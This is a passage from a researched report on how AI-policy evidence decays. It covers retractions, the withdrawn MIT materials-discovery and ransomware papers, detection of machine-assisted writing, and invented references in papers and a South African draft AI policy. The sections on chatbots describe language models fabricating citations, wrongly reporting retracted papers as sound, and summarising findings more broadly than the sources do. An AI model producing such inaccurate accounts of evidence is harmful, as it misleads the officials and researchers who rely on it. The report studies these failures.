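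A ban on releasing capable open models is a different matter. It would prevent only the harm that company-run models would not cause anyway. It would also reduce research, products and the independent scrutiny that open models allow, and the policy paper's sources did not estimate any of these losses. The minister would have needed evidence that open models add substantial danger, and there was none. There is some reason to favor a ban, because it can be lifted and a release cannot be undone. But the auditor doubted that governments would lift one, and expected limits on AI to tighten over time.

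A middle option, proposed in the paper on the follow-up experiment, is to hold developers liable for catastrophes and require them to carry insurance. This looks cheap if the risk is low, because insurers would then charge little. The auditor thought it would amount to a ban, since almost nobody would have released open-source software in 1995 under such a rule. It is hard to say how much insurers would charge for a risk that nobody had measured, which is another reason to have paid for the measurements first.

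The minister could therefore have justified requiring developers to test new models against an internet-only group and to publish the design and results. The minister could also have justified funding independent trials and better screening by suppliers of biological materials. The policy paper's actual recommendation, that developers assess the risks before an open release, is still justified after the audit because it requires only that the danger be plausible. The audit does not support a claim that existing open models were already helping attackers, or a ban that relied on that claim.

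A government that starts with tests also needs to decide in advance which results would tighten or loosen its rules. The *Science* researchers recommend such commitments, which would partly address the auditor's worry about limits that only tighten. A government could use Righetti's threshold of an extra 10% of graduates. The trial by Hong and colleagues did not measure exactly that, but a rough calculation from its counts suggests that models added at most about seven percentage points to the share of novices who completed the core tasks.

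That was with models from mid-2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, shows how much the question has changed since. Before releasing Beam, Reflection ran a small trial comparing it with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that people could already use. The trial involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result. This comparison can show no added risk from the new model even if both models help an attacker far more than the internet does. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

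## What happens to a claim when its source is retracted?

The warning about biological weapons gained better evidence after people had begun to repeat it, but a claim can also lose its evidence. A journal may retract the paper behind the claim, or a university may take down the report, and documents that already cite it stay the same unless somebody revises them.

### How a journal takes a paper back

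*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) describes several ways publishers can respond to a faulty paper. They attach a correction for a minor error, and retract the paper if a serious flaw invalidates its findings or if there is evidence of misconduct, such as invented data. A retracted paper normally stays online with a changed title, a watermarked PDF and a notice giving the reason. In the most severe cases, the publisher removes the paper from its site.

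The journal's editor or publisher decides whether to retract a paper. Authors can ask for a retraction and outsiders can complain, but editors usually let the authors respond and may wait for a university to investigate. Most large publishers belong to the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines are the usual standard, though publishers apply them differently.

Retraction takes time. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) gives a median delay of two years for articles published between 1980 and 2014. In *Two Decades of Scientific Misconduct in India* (2024), the average delay was about 32 months for journal articles, 11 months for conference papers, and 39 months for retractions over data integrity. Northwestern University's *Flawed research not retracted fast enough to prevent spread of misinformation* (2022) describes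 an analysis in which news and social media attention to a faulty paper had typically faded before the retraction.

### Why the notice seldom reaches the footnote

Suppose the labour ministry had cited a journal article for its 40% figure, and the journal retracted the article two years later. The publisher would put a notice on its website but would not normally write to the ministry. The officials who wrote the white paper might have changed jobs by then, and the PDF they saved would have no watermark showing the retraction.

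If the ministry had cited a think tank's report that cited the article, the ministry's reference list would contain no retracted work. Anyone who checked each of its sources in a retraction database would find nothing wrong. Most connections between AI policy documents and research are indirect in this way, at least by Cao and colleagues' count.

Researchers often miss retraction notices too, though they have more reason than officials to follow them. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* describes an analysis of open-access medical papers that found almost 50,000 citations to retracted work, 13,000 of them made after the retraction. More than 94% of these later citations did not mention the retraction, and in many cases the citing authors did not know about it.

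The typical retracted paper attracts few late citations. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew 400 retracted papers at random and found 397 in OpenAlex, an open index of research. Other works had cited 212 of these (53%) a year or more after the retraction. The median paper received one such citation, but a single paper received 637 of the 2,210 total. The harm is therefore concentrated in a few well-known papers, which are also the most likely to appear in a policy document.

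It is unclear whether notices slow citation. Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, describes a comparison of 172 papers on clinical trials by one nutrition researcher in *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds*. Journals had retracted 23, attached some other notice to 79 and done nothing about 70, and the notices made no difference to citation rates. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* reports that Wikipedia editors took a median of 3.68 years to correct a citation to a retracted paper.

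### Retracted research in policy documents

Malkov, Yaqub and Siepel (2023), in *The Spread of Retracted Research into Policy Literature*, combined three databases to find policy documents that cite retracted papers. They read the citations, classified them as positive or negative, and interviewed people who had written the documents. Policy documents had cited 2.3% of the retracted research.

Malkov and colleagues found that the share of retracted papers cited in policy documents was higher than one might have expected, and similar to some benchmarks for unretracted research. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024) found in *Science cited in policy documents* that policy documents had cited 3.9% of 18 million publications from 2010 to 2019, which is one possible benchmark. On that comparison, retracted papers are about 60% as likely as ordinary papers to be cited in policy documents, though the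 ratio is rough because the two figures cover different sets of papers. Retraction also explains less of the gap than it may seem to, because a paper can count as policy-cited if the citation came before the retraction.

More worryingly, positive citations were twice as common as negative ones, and many came after the retraction. Policy documents were also more likely to cite papers retracted for errors than papers retracted for other reasons. So policy writers were not mainly citing papers with sound findings that had been retracted for reasons such as duplicate publication.

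A writer who cites a paper approvingly after its retraction has probably not seen the notice, though some may have seen it and still trusted the finding. Classifying citations cannot distinguish these cases. But Malkov and colleagues found that some types of policy organisation were better than others at spotting problematic research, which suggests that checking procedures make a difference.

### Withdrawn preprints and vanished reports

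Preprints have no journal editor to retract them. On arXiv, authors normally request withdrawals themselves and leave a short comment instead of a formal notice. WithdrarXiv (Rao et al., 2024) collects these comments for papers withdrawn by September 2024. Its largest category, with 6,018 papers, covers errors that could invalidate the conclusions, such as flawed experiments and incorrect analyses or proofs.

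Many comments are of little use to someone who has cited the paper. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025), which used the dataset to test whether AI can find errors, quotes one that gives only "some mistakes" as the reason. The study kept 1,225 of the 6,018 cases after excluding vague comments, duplicates and errors that nobody could have detected from the manuscript. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) examined 26 mathematics papers that their authors had withdrawn because the result was already known. Fourteen did not name the earlier work, so a reader who wanted to cite it instead would have had to search for it.

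A journal can also retract an article while its preprint stays online with no notice of the retraction. Journals seldom mention the preprint, and the server's staff may not learn of the retraction unless the author tells them.

Working papers and reports have no common procedure of any kind.

| Source | Who usually decides | What a reader finds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | editor or publisher | the article, marked, with a notice |
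| arXiv preprint | author | a comment, often short |
| Working paper or report | the host | whatever the host chooses, possibly nothing |

Two AI papers from 2024 and 2025 show how much depends on what the host does.

### The materials-discovery paper

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* on arXiv. It described a US company that gave an AI tool to more than 1,000 materials scientists, some earlier than others. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study*, the paper credited the tool with 44% more new materials, 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovation. The reported gains went mostly to scientists who were already productive. *The Economist* and *The Wall Street Journal* cited the paper, as did two official bodies, according to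 Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

An analyst at the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of the US Congress, summarised the study on 27 March 2025 in *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work*. The other two case studies in the report had found that AI helped less experienced workers most, and the analyst used the contrast to argue that the effect depends on the tool.

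The other official body was the European Central Bank. Its president cited the paper five days later in a speech in Frankfurt (Lagarde, 2025, *The transformative power of AI*). She did not repeat the 44% figure. She used the paper, along with one study of entrepreneurs and one of investors, to support the claim that AI benefits high performers most in complex tasks. She concluded that labour market inequality would probably rise.

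Neither the analyst nor the bank could have known that the paper was already in doubt. Two MIT economists whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in a footnote, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, had taken concerns about it to the university, which began a confidential review in early February. MIT announced the result on 16 May in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), writing that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT had directed Toner-Rodgers to request the paper's withdrawal from arXiv. He had not done so, so MIT asked arXiv to mark it as withdrawn. MIT also contacted the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where he had submitted the paper.

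arXiv then removed the paper, citing the validity of the data and incomplete approval from an institutional review board, the kind of committee that vets research on people. The explanation appears in an editor's note to The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), a podcast episode from January about the study.

The Congressional Research Service corrected its briefing within days. The new version, dated 16 May, has two case studies and ends with a note that names the deleted paper and quotes MIT's warning. The analyst also rewrote the conclusion, since the contrast between experienced and inexperienced workers had depended on the paper. According to the new version, AI tools helped the less experienced workers in both remaining studies. The first version is still on EveryCRSReport.com, a separate site that republishes the service's work.

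On 7 July 2026, more than a year after MIT's statement, footnote 15 of Lagarde's speech on the European Central Bank's website still cited the paper, with no note. There is a case for keeping a speech as the speaker gave it, and a bracketed line in the footnote would still have done that. Her conclusion may well hold, because the other two studies still support it, but it has less evidence behind it than the footnotes imply.

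MIT did not disclose what was wrong with the data, citing student privacy law, and it offered no evidence that AI fails to help materials scientists. A reader whose confidence rose from 20% to 43% because of this paper should therefore go back to 20%, but has no reason to go lower.

### The ransomware paper

The second paper was *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research centre at MIT's business school, issued it as a working paper on 10 April 2025. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the four authors worked at MIT and two at Safe Security, a company that sells AI-based security products.

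The centre repeated the claim in its quarterly bulletin, *Newsletter #59* (2025), as "80% of ransomware attacks are now powered by AI". In September the trade site SecureWorld gave the figure as 80.83% of 2,800 incidents and told readers that it "isn't theoretical" (Sivesind, 2025, *When Ransomware Meets AI*). By then the claim carried MIT's name, a sample size and a percentage given to two decimal places, so a government adviser would have had little reason to doubt it.

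Security specialists who read the paper ridiculed it. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors ransomware groups, called it "absolutely ridiculous", as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported, and Marcus Hutchins mocked its methods. Beaumont objected that the paper claimed without evidence that almost every major ransomware group used AI, and that it included Emotet, malware that had been defunct for years. The paper also cited reports by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, for the use of generative AI, although according to Beaumont those reports never mention AI. If he is right, those citations are what Greenberg called invention, and checking a single footnote against its source would have exposed the problem. Beaumont added that several MIT academics, including Siegel, sat on Safe Security's advisory board, and that the paper did not disclose this.

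Counting attacks by group is also a problem because a gang that drafts its emails with a chatbot uses AI, but AI doesn't necessarily drive its attacks. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, critics could not tell how the paper determined that an attack involved AI.

By early November 2025, MIT Sloan had removed the paper and given the accompanying blog post a more neutral title about AI in cyberattacks generally. The share of ransomware attacks that involved AI in 2024 remains unknown, because critics objected to the paper's method and none offered their own count.

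Anyone correcting a citation to the Toner-Rodgers paper can point to a statement in which MIT named the work, gave a date and told readers not to rely on it. The Congressional Research Service could quote that statement. When a host deletes a report, however, a reader who follows an old footnote may find a dead link, which could equally mean that the website has moved. The citing document then looks out of date when it is actually unsupported.

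### Do chatbots warn their users?

An official who asks an AI assistant about a paper may not learn that it has been retracted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three openly released models that had no internet access. He gave them the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models wrongly answered no in 82% to 88% of cases. When they did identify a retraction, the reason they gave was often wrong, even when detailed.

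The models rarely claimed that an article had been retracted when it had not. Among 34,070 unretracted articles, Thelwall counted 55 such claims when the models had the full text and 28 when they had only the title and abstract. A model's claim that a paper has been retracted therefore justifies a quick check, but its statement that a paper has not been retracted is almost no evidence.

Commercial chatbots have also been unreliable at identifying retracted papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers*. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and others a list of 132 references and asked which had been retracted. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else, and the rest were his other papers and works by people with the same surname and initial.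 The list was deliberately confusing, so an ordinary bibliography might be easier.

Training data offers a partial explanation. Gracia searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, for 38,422 retracted papers and estimates that it contains about 12,200 of them. For 79% of those in a sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. After his first check of the matching method failed, he measured its error rate on 150 new cases before making the estimate. A single AI model did most of the reading and classifying in his study, and he co-founded the company that develops the tool he used, so others should repeat the work.

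Gracia's experiment with EU law suggests a remedy. The EU sometimes publishes a law with a mistake and corrects it later. The French text of one directive, for example, required employers to keep certain records for at least one year instead of two. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 such passages and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than chance. When he added each passage's date and labelled the corrected version as a correction, the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time. The labels made the task easy, but the result suggests that models fail mainly because they lack information about the correction. Retraction notices could be supplied in the same way.

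Thelwall limits his conclusion to models that cannot or do not check online. An assistant with web search can find a retraction notice if there is one. In the ransomware case, Techzine reported that Google's AI-written search summary noted the lack of evidence for the percentage. Search helps much less when a host has deleted a report without explanation.

### Why few retractions are no reassurance

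Computer science has a lower retraction rate than medicine, and its retractions have often concerned plagiarism, disputed authorship or duplicate publication, according to the studies summarised in *The Impact of International Collaborations with Highly Publishing Countries in Computer Science* (2025). The lower rate does not show that its findings are more reliable, because the number of retractions depends on how many papers are wrong, how often somebody notices, and how often the publisher then acts.

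Retraction rates differ widely between publishers. In Oppenlaender's comparison of 46,087 retractions, Elsevier retracted about 4 papers in every 10,000, and Hindawi, which Wiley bought in 2021, retracted 320. The ACM, the main professional society for computing, retracted 5.65, which looks normal, but 98.3% of its 354 retractions came from one incident. That leaves about six others in a catalogue that goes back to 1997 and, at the reported rate, holds roughly 600,000 papers. Apart from that incident, the ACM has retracted about 0.1 papers in every 10,000, compared with Elsevier's 4.

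Some of the gap is expected because Elsevier publishes a lot of medicine, but computing papers are unlikely to be forty times sounder. The ACM calls its retraction threshold "extremely high", and its record contains no retractions for plagiarism, misconduct or concerns about data. It also keeps removed works in an archive that outsiders cannot inspect. This matters for AI governance because the ACM publishes the proceedings of FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in AI.

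Preprints make retraction counts even less informative. Suppose 200 of 10,000 journal articles and 200 of 10,000 preprints contain serious errors. If readers notice the errors in half of the flawed articles and editors retract two-fifths of those, there will be 40 retractions. If readers notice the errors in a fifth of the flawed preprints and authors withdraw a tenth of those, there will be four withdrawals. The preprints would have a tenth as many removals despite having the same rate of serious errors.

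Preprints made up about two-fifths of the research that commenters cited to US regulators on AI, and many other influential claims come from company, consultancy and police reports. Europol's sentence about synthetic content and NANDA's about failed pilots did not appear in a journal, so no journal can retract them, and a search for retracted sources would not flag either.

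## How do language models change what is written and cited?

Long before chatbots existed, writers dropped caveats and cited papers they had not read. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many have also used language models for some of their reading, drafting and referencing. These models can reproduce the same errors faster and generate citations to works that do not exist.

### Estimating how much text is machine-assisted

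Few authors say when they have used a language model, so researchers look for signs of it in word choice. Models overuse certain ordinary words, such as "these" and "potential". Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, used 379 of these marker words to study 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with the 33% projected from the steady trend until 2022.

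Call the observed share q and the share expected from human writing p. If a model helped with a proportion β of the abstracts, and a share m of those contain the word, then:

q = (1 − β)p + βm, so β = (q − p) / (m − p)

Nobody can observe m, because nobody knows which abstracts a model helped with. But m cannot exceed 1, so β is at least (q − p) / (1 − p). For the word "these", this bound is 0.17 / 0.67, so a model helped with at least 25% of the abstracts.

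This minimum is low because many assisted abstracts don't contain "these". Holzwarth and colleagues raised it by counting papers that contain any word from a larger set. Once almost every assisted paper contains at least one of the words, m is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share. In simulations where they knew the true share, their estimates were within two percentage points of it.

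They estimate that by December 2025 a model had helped with 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. The figure for full papers is higher because help with a single paragraph is enough to count. Translation and polishing also count, so the figure does not mean that models wrote 89% of the text. The method's weakest step is extending the pre-2023 trend for three years. People may have picked up the models' vocabulary, which would make the estimate too high, or learned to avoid it, which would make it too low.

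The same evidence is weak for any one document. A third of human-written abstracts would contain "these" anyway, so the word is at most three times as likely to appear in a machine-written one. Across thousands of abstracts, however, a rise from 33% to 50% is far too large to be chance. Errors also matter less in the aggregate. If a program wrongly flags 2% of human-written papers, a researcher can subtract two percentage points from the total, but an editor who runs it on 1,000 such papers will wrongly accuse about 20 authors. Unaided readers usually identified machine-written text about as well as chance in the studies that *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* cites (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026).

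Liang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, applied a related method to 1,121,912 papers posted or published between January 2020 and September 2024. They counted words in papers that predate ChatGPT and in model-generated versions, then found the mixture of the two that best fitted each month's papers. In tests on mixtures they had made themselves, the errors were under 3.5 percentage points. The method also put the machine-modified share of computer science abstracts at 2.4% for November 2022, before almost anyone could have used ChatGPT, so a couple of points in the later estimates are probably false positives.

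| Source | Period | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | September 2024 | sentences in computer science abstracts | 22.5% |
| Liang and colleagues | September 2024 | sentences in abstracts from *Nature* and 14 sister journals | 8.9% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | 2024 | biomedical papers with any assistance | 52% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | December 2025 | biomedical papers with any assistance | 89% |

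*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) gives a more cautious estimate, that around 10% of papers published in 2024 show signs of a model's involvement. Holzwarth and colleagues argue that such figures are too low because they rely on the gap q − p, which is only a minimum. Their higher estimates are closer to the results of a publisher's survey from mid-2025, in which over 70% of researchers reported using models for help with writing.

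Researchers who adopt these tools also seem to write more papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints up to June 2024 and compared authors' output before and after their first abstract with signs of language model use. Output rose by 36% on arXiv and 60% on SSRN, a server for working papers in social science, law and the humanities, relative to similar authors without such signs. Some of the increase may not be due to the tools, because the comparison depends on classifying individual abstracts, and authors who are already writing more have more chances to have one flagged.

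Kusumegi and colleagues also found that complex prose had become a misleading sign of quality. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of reaching a peer-reviewed venue among papers without signs of language model use, but a lower chance among model-assisted papers. Officials who judge an unfamiliar preprint partly by how professional it sounds can therefore no longer rely on that test.

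### Signs of AI in government documents

*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) reports a pilot study of 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese sources. The study used Pangram, a commercial detector that splits each document into passages and reports what fraction looks machine-written. The average fraction was near zero for every source in 2021 but significantly above zero for four of the ten by 2026.

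| Source | Documents from 2026 | Text flagged | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, Chinese army newspaper (commentary) | 100 | 14% | yes |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | 100 | 13% | yes |
| Chinese science ministry (work briefings) | 42 | 11% | yes |
| *Military Review*, US Army journal | 35 | 10% | yes |
| DARPA, US defence research agency (news) | 13 | 8% | no |
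| State Council of China (formal policy documents) | 19 | 1% | no |
| Chinese government portal (policy commentary) | 100 | 1% | no |
| US Federal Register (AI-related documents) | 86 | 1% | no |
| Chinese ministries (AI-related documents) | 65 | under 1% | no |
| White House science office (news) | 5 | none | no |

The clear signs of language model use are mostly in text that explains or promotes policy. The Cyberspace Administration writes many of China's rules on generative AI, but the sample from its website also includes news and commentary. One document that the detector flagged in full was a commentary praising a new policy. *Military Review* prints essays by serving officers and defence researchers, so it reflects their habits more than the Pentagon's. The formal texts, in the Federal Register and from the State Council, show almost no signs of language model use.

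An official could still have used a model to find evidence or summarise the studies behind a rule and then written the text by hand, which would leave no trace. Flagged text also need not be less accurate. Some of the samples are tiny. If a fifth of the White House science office's news items contained machine-written text, a sample of five would include none of those items about a third of the time. Few outsiders have tested Pangram's detector on Chinese text, and the company helped fund the study.

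Other official writing shows similar growth. Suvanto and colleagues trained a detector on parliamentary texts from before 2021 and machine-written counterparts. By 2026 it flagged at least one paragraph in over 15% of written statements to the UK Parliament and over 9% of motions in the Swedish parliament. Most of the flagged documents did not disclose machine assistance. These are shares of documents, so they are not comparable with the shares of text in the pilot. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimated, using the word-frequency method, that nearly 14% of the text in United Nations press releases was machine-assisted by late 2024.

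### How a model invents a reference

Suppose the official at the labour ministry asks a chatbot without web search for an academic source for the 40% figure. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that a language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The model retains statistical patterns from its training and has no catalogue of publications to search.

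1. The request makes something in the form of a reference the likeliest continuation, and a reference begins with a surname. People who have published a lot on recruitment appear often in the training text alongside that subject, so one of their names is likely.
2. Given the name and the request, words such as "managers", "hiring" and "algorithmic" are likely in the title, and they combine into something plausible.
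3. The main journals in the field appear in the training text thousands of times, so a real one comes out, correctly spelled.
4. The year, volume, page numbers and DOI follow the usual format, with digits that may match nothing or belong to another paper.

The software never checks whether the reference it generates exists. It still often cites famous papers correctly, because their titles appear so often in the training text that the exact wording is the most likely sequence. If each word of a ten-word title has a 99% chance of being right, the whole title will be correct about 90% of the time. At 80% per word, which might be typical of an obscure paper, that falls to about 11%.

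Published examples fit this account. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found a conference paper that cited a non-existent article with three named authors, a real journal, a volume number and page numbers. The link in the reference led to a different paper. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an early test in which every invented reference paired a real journal with a non-existent title. The invented references were also more likely than the genuine ones to include a web link (18% against 5%), so a link is not good evidence that a reference is genuine unless somebody opens it.

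The best-known fabrication rates come from the same 2023 test, in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. In a 2024 test on medical reviews, GPT-4 invented 28.6% of its references and Google's Bard invented 91.4%. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) found no match for about 36% of GPT-4's references in a large index of papers. These models are all now obsolete, and GPT-4's three rates, which range from 18% to 36%, cannot be interpreted without knowing the task.

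With search, a language model can copy a paper's title from real search results instead of reconstructing it, which reduces the number of invented references. Some invention persists because the model may still answer from its training or fill in a missing detail, and the search results may themselves list a work that does not exist. The model can also cite a real paper for a claim the paper does not support. Checking that the paper exists would not catch this error, so as search improves, a larger share of the remaining errors should be ones that can be caught only by reading the source.

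### Invented references in published papers

The tests above measure what models produce when asked. The number of invented references that reach readers also depends on how many authors use the models' suggestions and how many check them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched several databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Such databases always lack some real works, so the study counted as invented only the failed matches in excess of the rate before language models became common, which was stable.

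| Collection | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (mostly journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

An estimated 146,932 invented references entered the four collections in 2025, assuming the trends continued to December. SSRN is the most likely of the four to hold legal and social science research on AI governance, and about one in 52 of its references was invented. The steepest growth began in mid-2024, when web search in language models was already spreading. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newer tools that gather citations from the web automatically may be partly responsible, though they could not tell from their data which tools authors used.

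Other counts are much lower. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares Zhao and colleagues' work with a study in the *Lancet*, which found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers over about three years. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many for a single month in PubMed Central. The *Lancet* study verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, so it may have missed fabricated references that had neither. Zhao and colleagues' estimate may be too high, because an excess of failed matches would also include any real sources that became harder to find after 2022, such as company web pages that the filters failed to remove. Both studies found a rising trend, which is more certain than either total.

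Audits of accepted conference papers also show a sharp rise in invented references. Sakai and colleagues examined 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Software flagged 2,950 papers with references it could not match. The researchers checked these by hand and found at least one invented reference in 295 of them. Most of the false alarms came from scanning or matching errors. The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%), and the share was 3.7% at the last conference of 2025.

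The 2026 paper on reference hallucinations that describes the early tests also cites this audit, and reports an increase of more than tenfold "from 2024 (0.28% of papers) to 2025 (2.59%)". This is a small example of citation drift, because the share of papers rose only about ninefold. The number of affected papers rose nearly fourteenfold, faster than the share because the conferences had grown.

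The problem has continued into 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that 2.3% of papers at that year's SIGCSE technical symposium, a conference on computing education, contained an invented reference. Most of the suspicious references it examined were ordinary errors.

Moderators and reviewers catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv pass moderation, which does not include a check of reference lists. In 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that journals later published, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the journal version. They are hard to notice because a typical affected paper has only one or two among dozens of genuine references. This also makes it unlikely that a few fraudulent authors account for most of them.

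Some invented works are now being cited. An author may copy a reference from another paper's bibliography, or from Google Scholar, which lists some works only because other papers cite them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but already appear in other papers' references. This is the Woozle effect, except that the chain of citations starts with no study at all. A check that relies only on Google Scholar would accept such a reference as real. Zhao and colleagues' method has the same weakness, because they accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. They would therefore have missed any invented work that had been cited widely enough.

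An invented reference in a paper does not prove that the paper's author used a language model. Sakai and colleagues advise conferences against punishing authors solely because a paper contains one, since the author may have trusted a faulty database or reference manager.

### Famous papers and broader claims

A model can also distort the evidence by favoring highly cited papers, even when all its references are real. Algaba and colleagues took 166 machine learning papers, removed the details of the works they cited, and asked GPT-4 to suggest the missing references. The real papers it suggested had a median of 1,326 more citations than the papers originally cited. This bias remained after controlling for age, venue, title length and number of authors, and it also appeared in newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

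A preference for highly cited papers is different from Greenberg's citation bias, which favours papers that support a claim, but the two can coincide. In his network, the supportive papers had received 94% of the citations, so a model that favours highly cited work would recommend them and leave out the contrary data.

Evidence from actual use is mixed. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after authors adopted language models, they cited slightly newer works and works with about 2% lower citation impact, the opposite of what Algaba's experiment would predict. But Zhao and colleagues found that papers with invented references also favour prominent authors in their genuine references. The difference may lie in how people use the tools. GPT-4 had no search tool in Algaba's experiment, and authors who publish invented references have probably copied a model's suggestions without checking them.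 Most adopters in Kusumegi's data may instead have used a model to polish their prose, or to search for papers they then read.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found that language models' summaries of research can state findings more broadly than the papers do. A summary of the recruitment survey might say that "managers expect to try AI" and omit that all of them worked at software firms. A single summary can drop both the sample size and the industry, which human writers lost over two documents. The official who reads the summary may then cite the survey as if they had read the survey itself.

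Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025), in *Sci2Pol*, asked 13 models to write policy briefs from scientific papers and compared the results with 85 briefs by the papers' own authors. In examples that experts reviewed, models left out key numbers, methods and context, and sometimes added figures or causal claims that were not in the paper. These examples show the types of error but not how often they occur, and newer models may make fewer.

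### How publishers and arXiv have responded

In 2023 the main bodies that advise journals on ethics ruled that an AI system cannot be an author and that researchers must declare its use. Journals that first banned machine-written text now mostly require disclosure instead. *Science*, for example, first prohibited such text and now allows AI writing assistance if authors declare it.

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, tested whether journals' AI policies had any effect. Of 5,114 leading journals, 3,556 required disclosure in January 2025 and only 27 banned AI outright. Machine-assisted text grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy, which is unsurprising because nearly all the policies permit help with writing. Whether authors disclose AI use is a better test of the policies. Among 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76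 disclosed it in the methods or acknowledgements.

The share of papers disclosing AI use had risen to 0.43% by early 2025. He and Bu calculate that about 40 papers used AI for every one that disclosed it, but they divide the estimated share of text written with AI by the share of papers that disclosed using it. Since many papers contain only a little AI-assisted text, the true ratio is probably higher. If at least 52% of papers used AI, the share that Holzwarth and colleagues estimate for biomedicine in 2024, the ratio was more than 100 to 1.

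Two-thirds of the disclosures came from journals with a policy. If journals publish similar numbers of papers, about two-thirds of all papers would come from those journals too, so there is little sign that the policies prompted the disclosures. It may be too early to tell, because He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its policy. Some journals also collect disclosures in forms that readers never see, and authors may fear that admitting to AI use will count against them in review.

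Even if every author disclosed using a language model, the disclosures would not show whether the references are sound. Lin argues that publishers' policies focus on risks such as verbatim copying, when it would be more useful to ask whether a tool relied on its training or on current sources, and how the author verified its claims.

arXiv has limited volume instead. It already required outside peer review for review articles and position papers in computer science, and on 1 October 2026 it capped every submitter at two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains on arXiv's blog that the time it took to write a paper used to limit submissions, and that AI has removed this limit. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support requests for its staff and volunteer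 moderators. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. According to 闻乐 (2026), who covered the change for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, rejected papers count towards the limit, and submissions in arXiv's AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years.

The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteer moderators have, and penalises people who use AI to do good work quickly. She discloses at the start of her post that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, organised her complaints into a draft. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large teams can take turns submitting.

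The cap should give moderators more time for each paper, but it does not require them to check references. Invented references are spread thinly across many authors' papers, so most of those authors could stay within the limit and still post them.

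## How did invented references get into government documents?

Invented references have also reached documents that ministers and cabinets approved. The best documented case is the *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), which South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published for public comment on 10 April 2026. The minister withdrew it sixteen days later because at least six of its 67 references were made up.

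### Who had approved the draft

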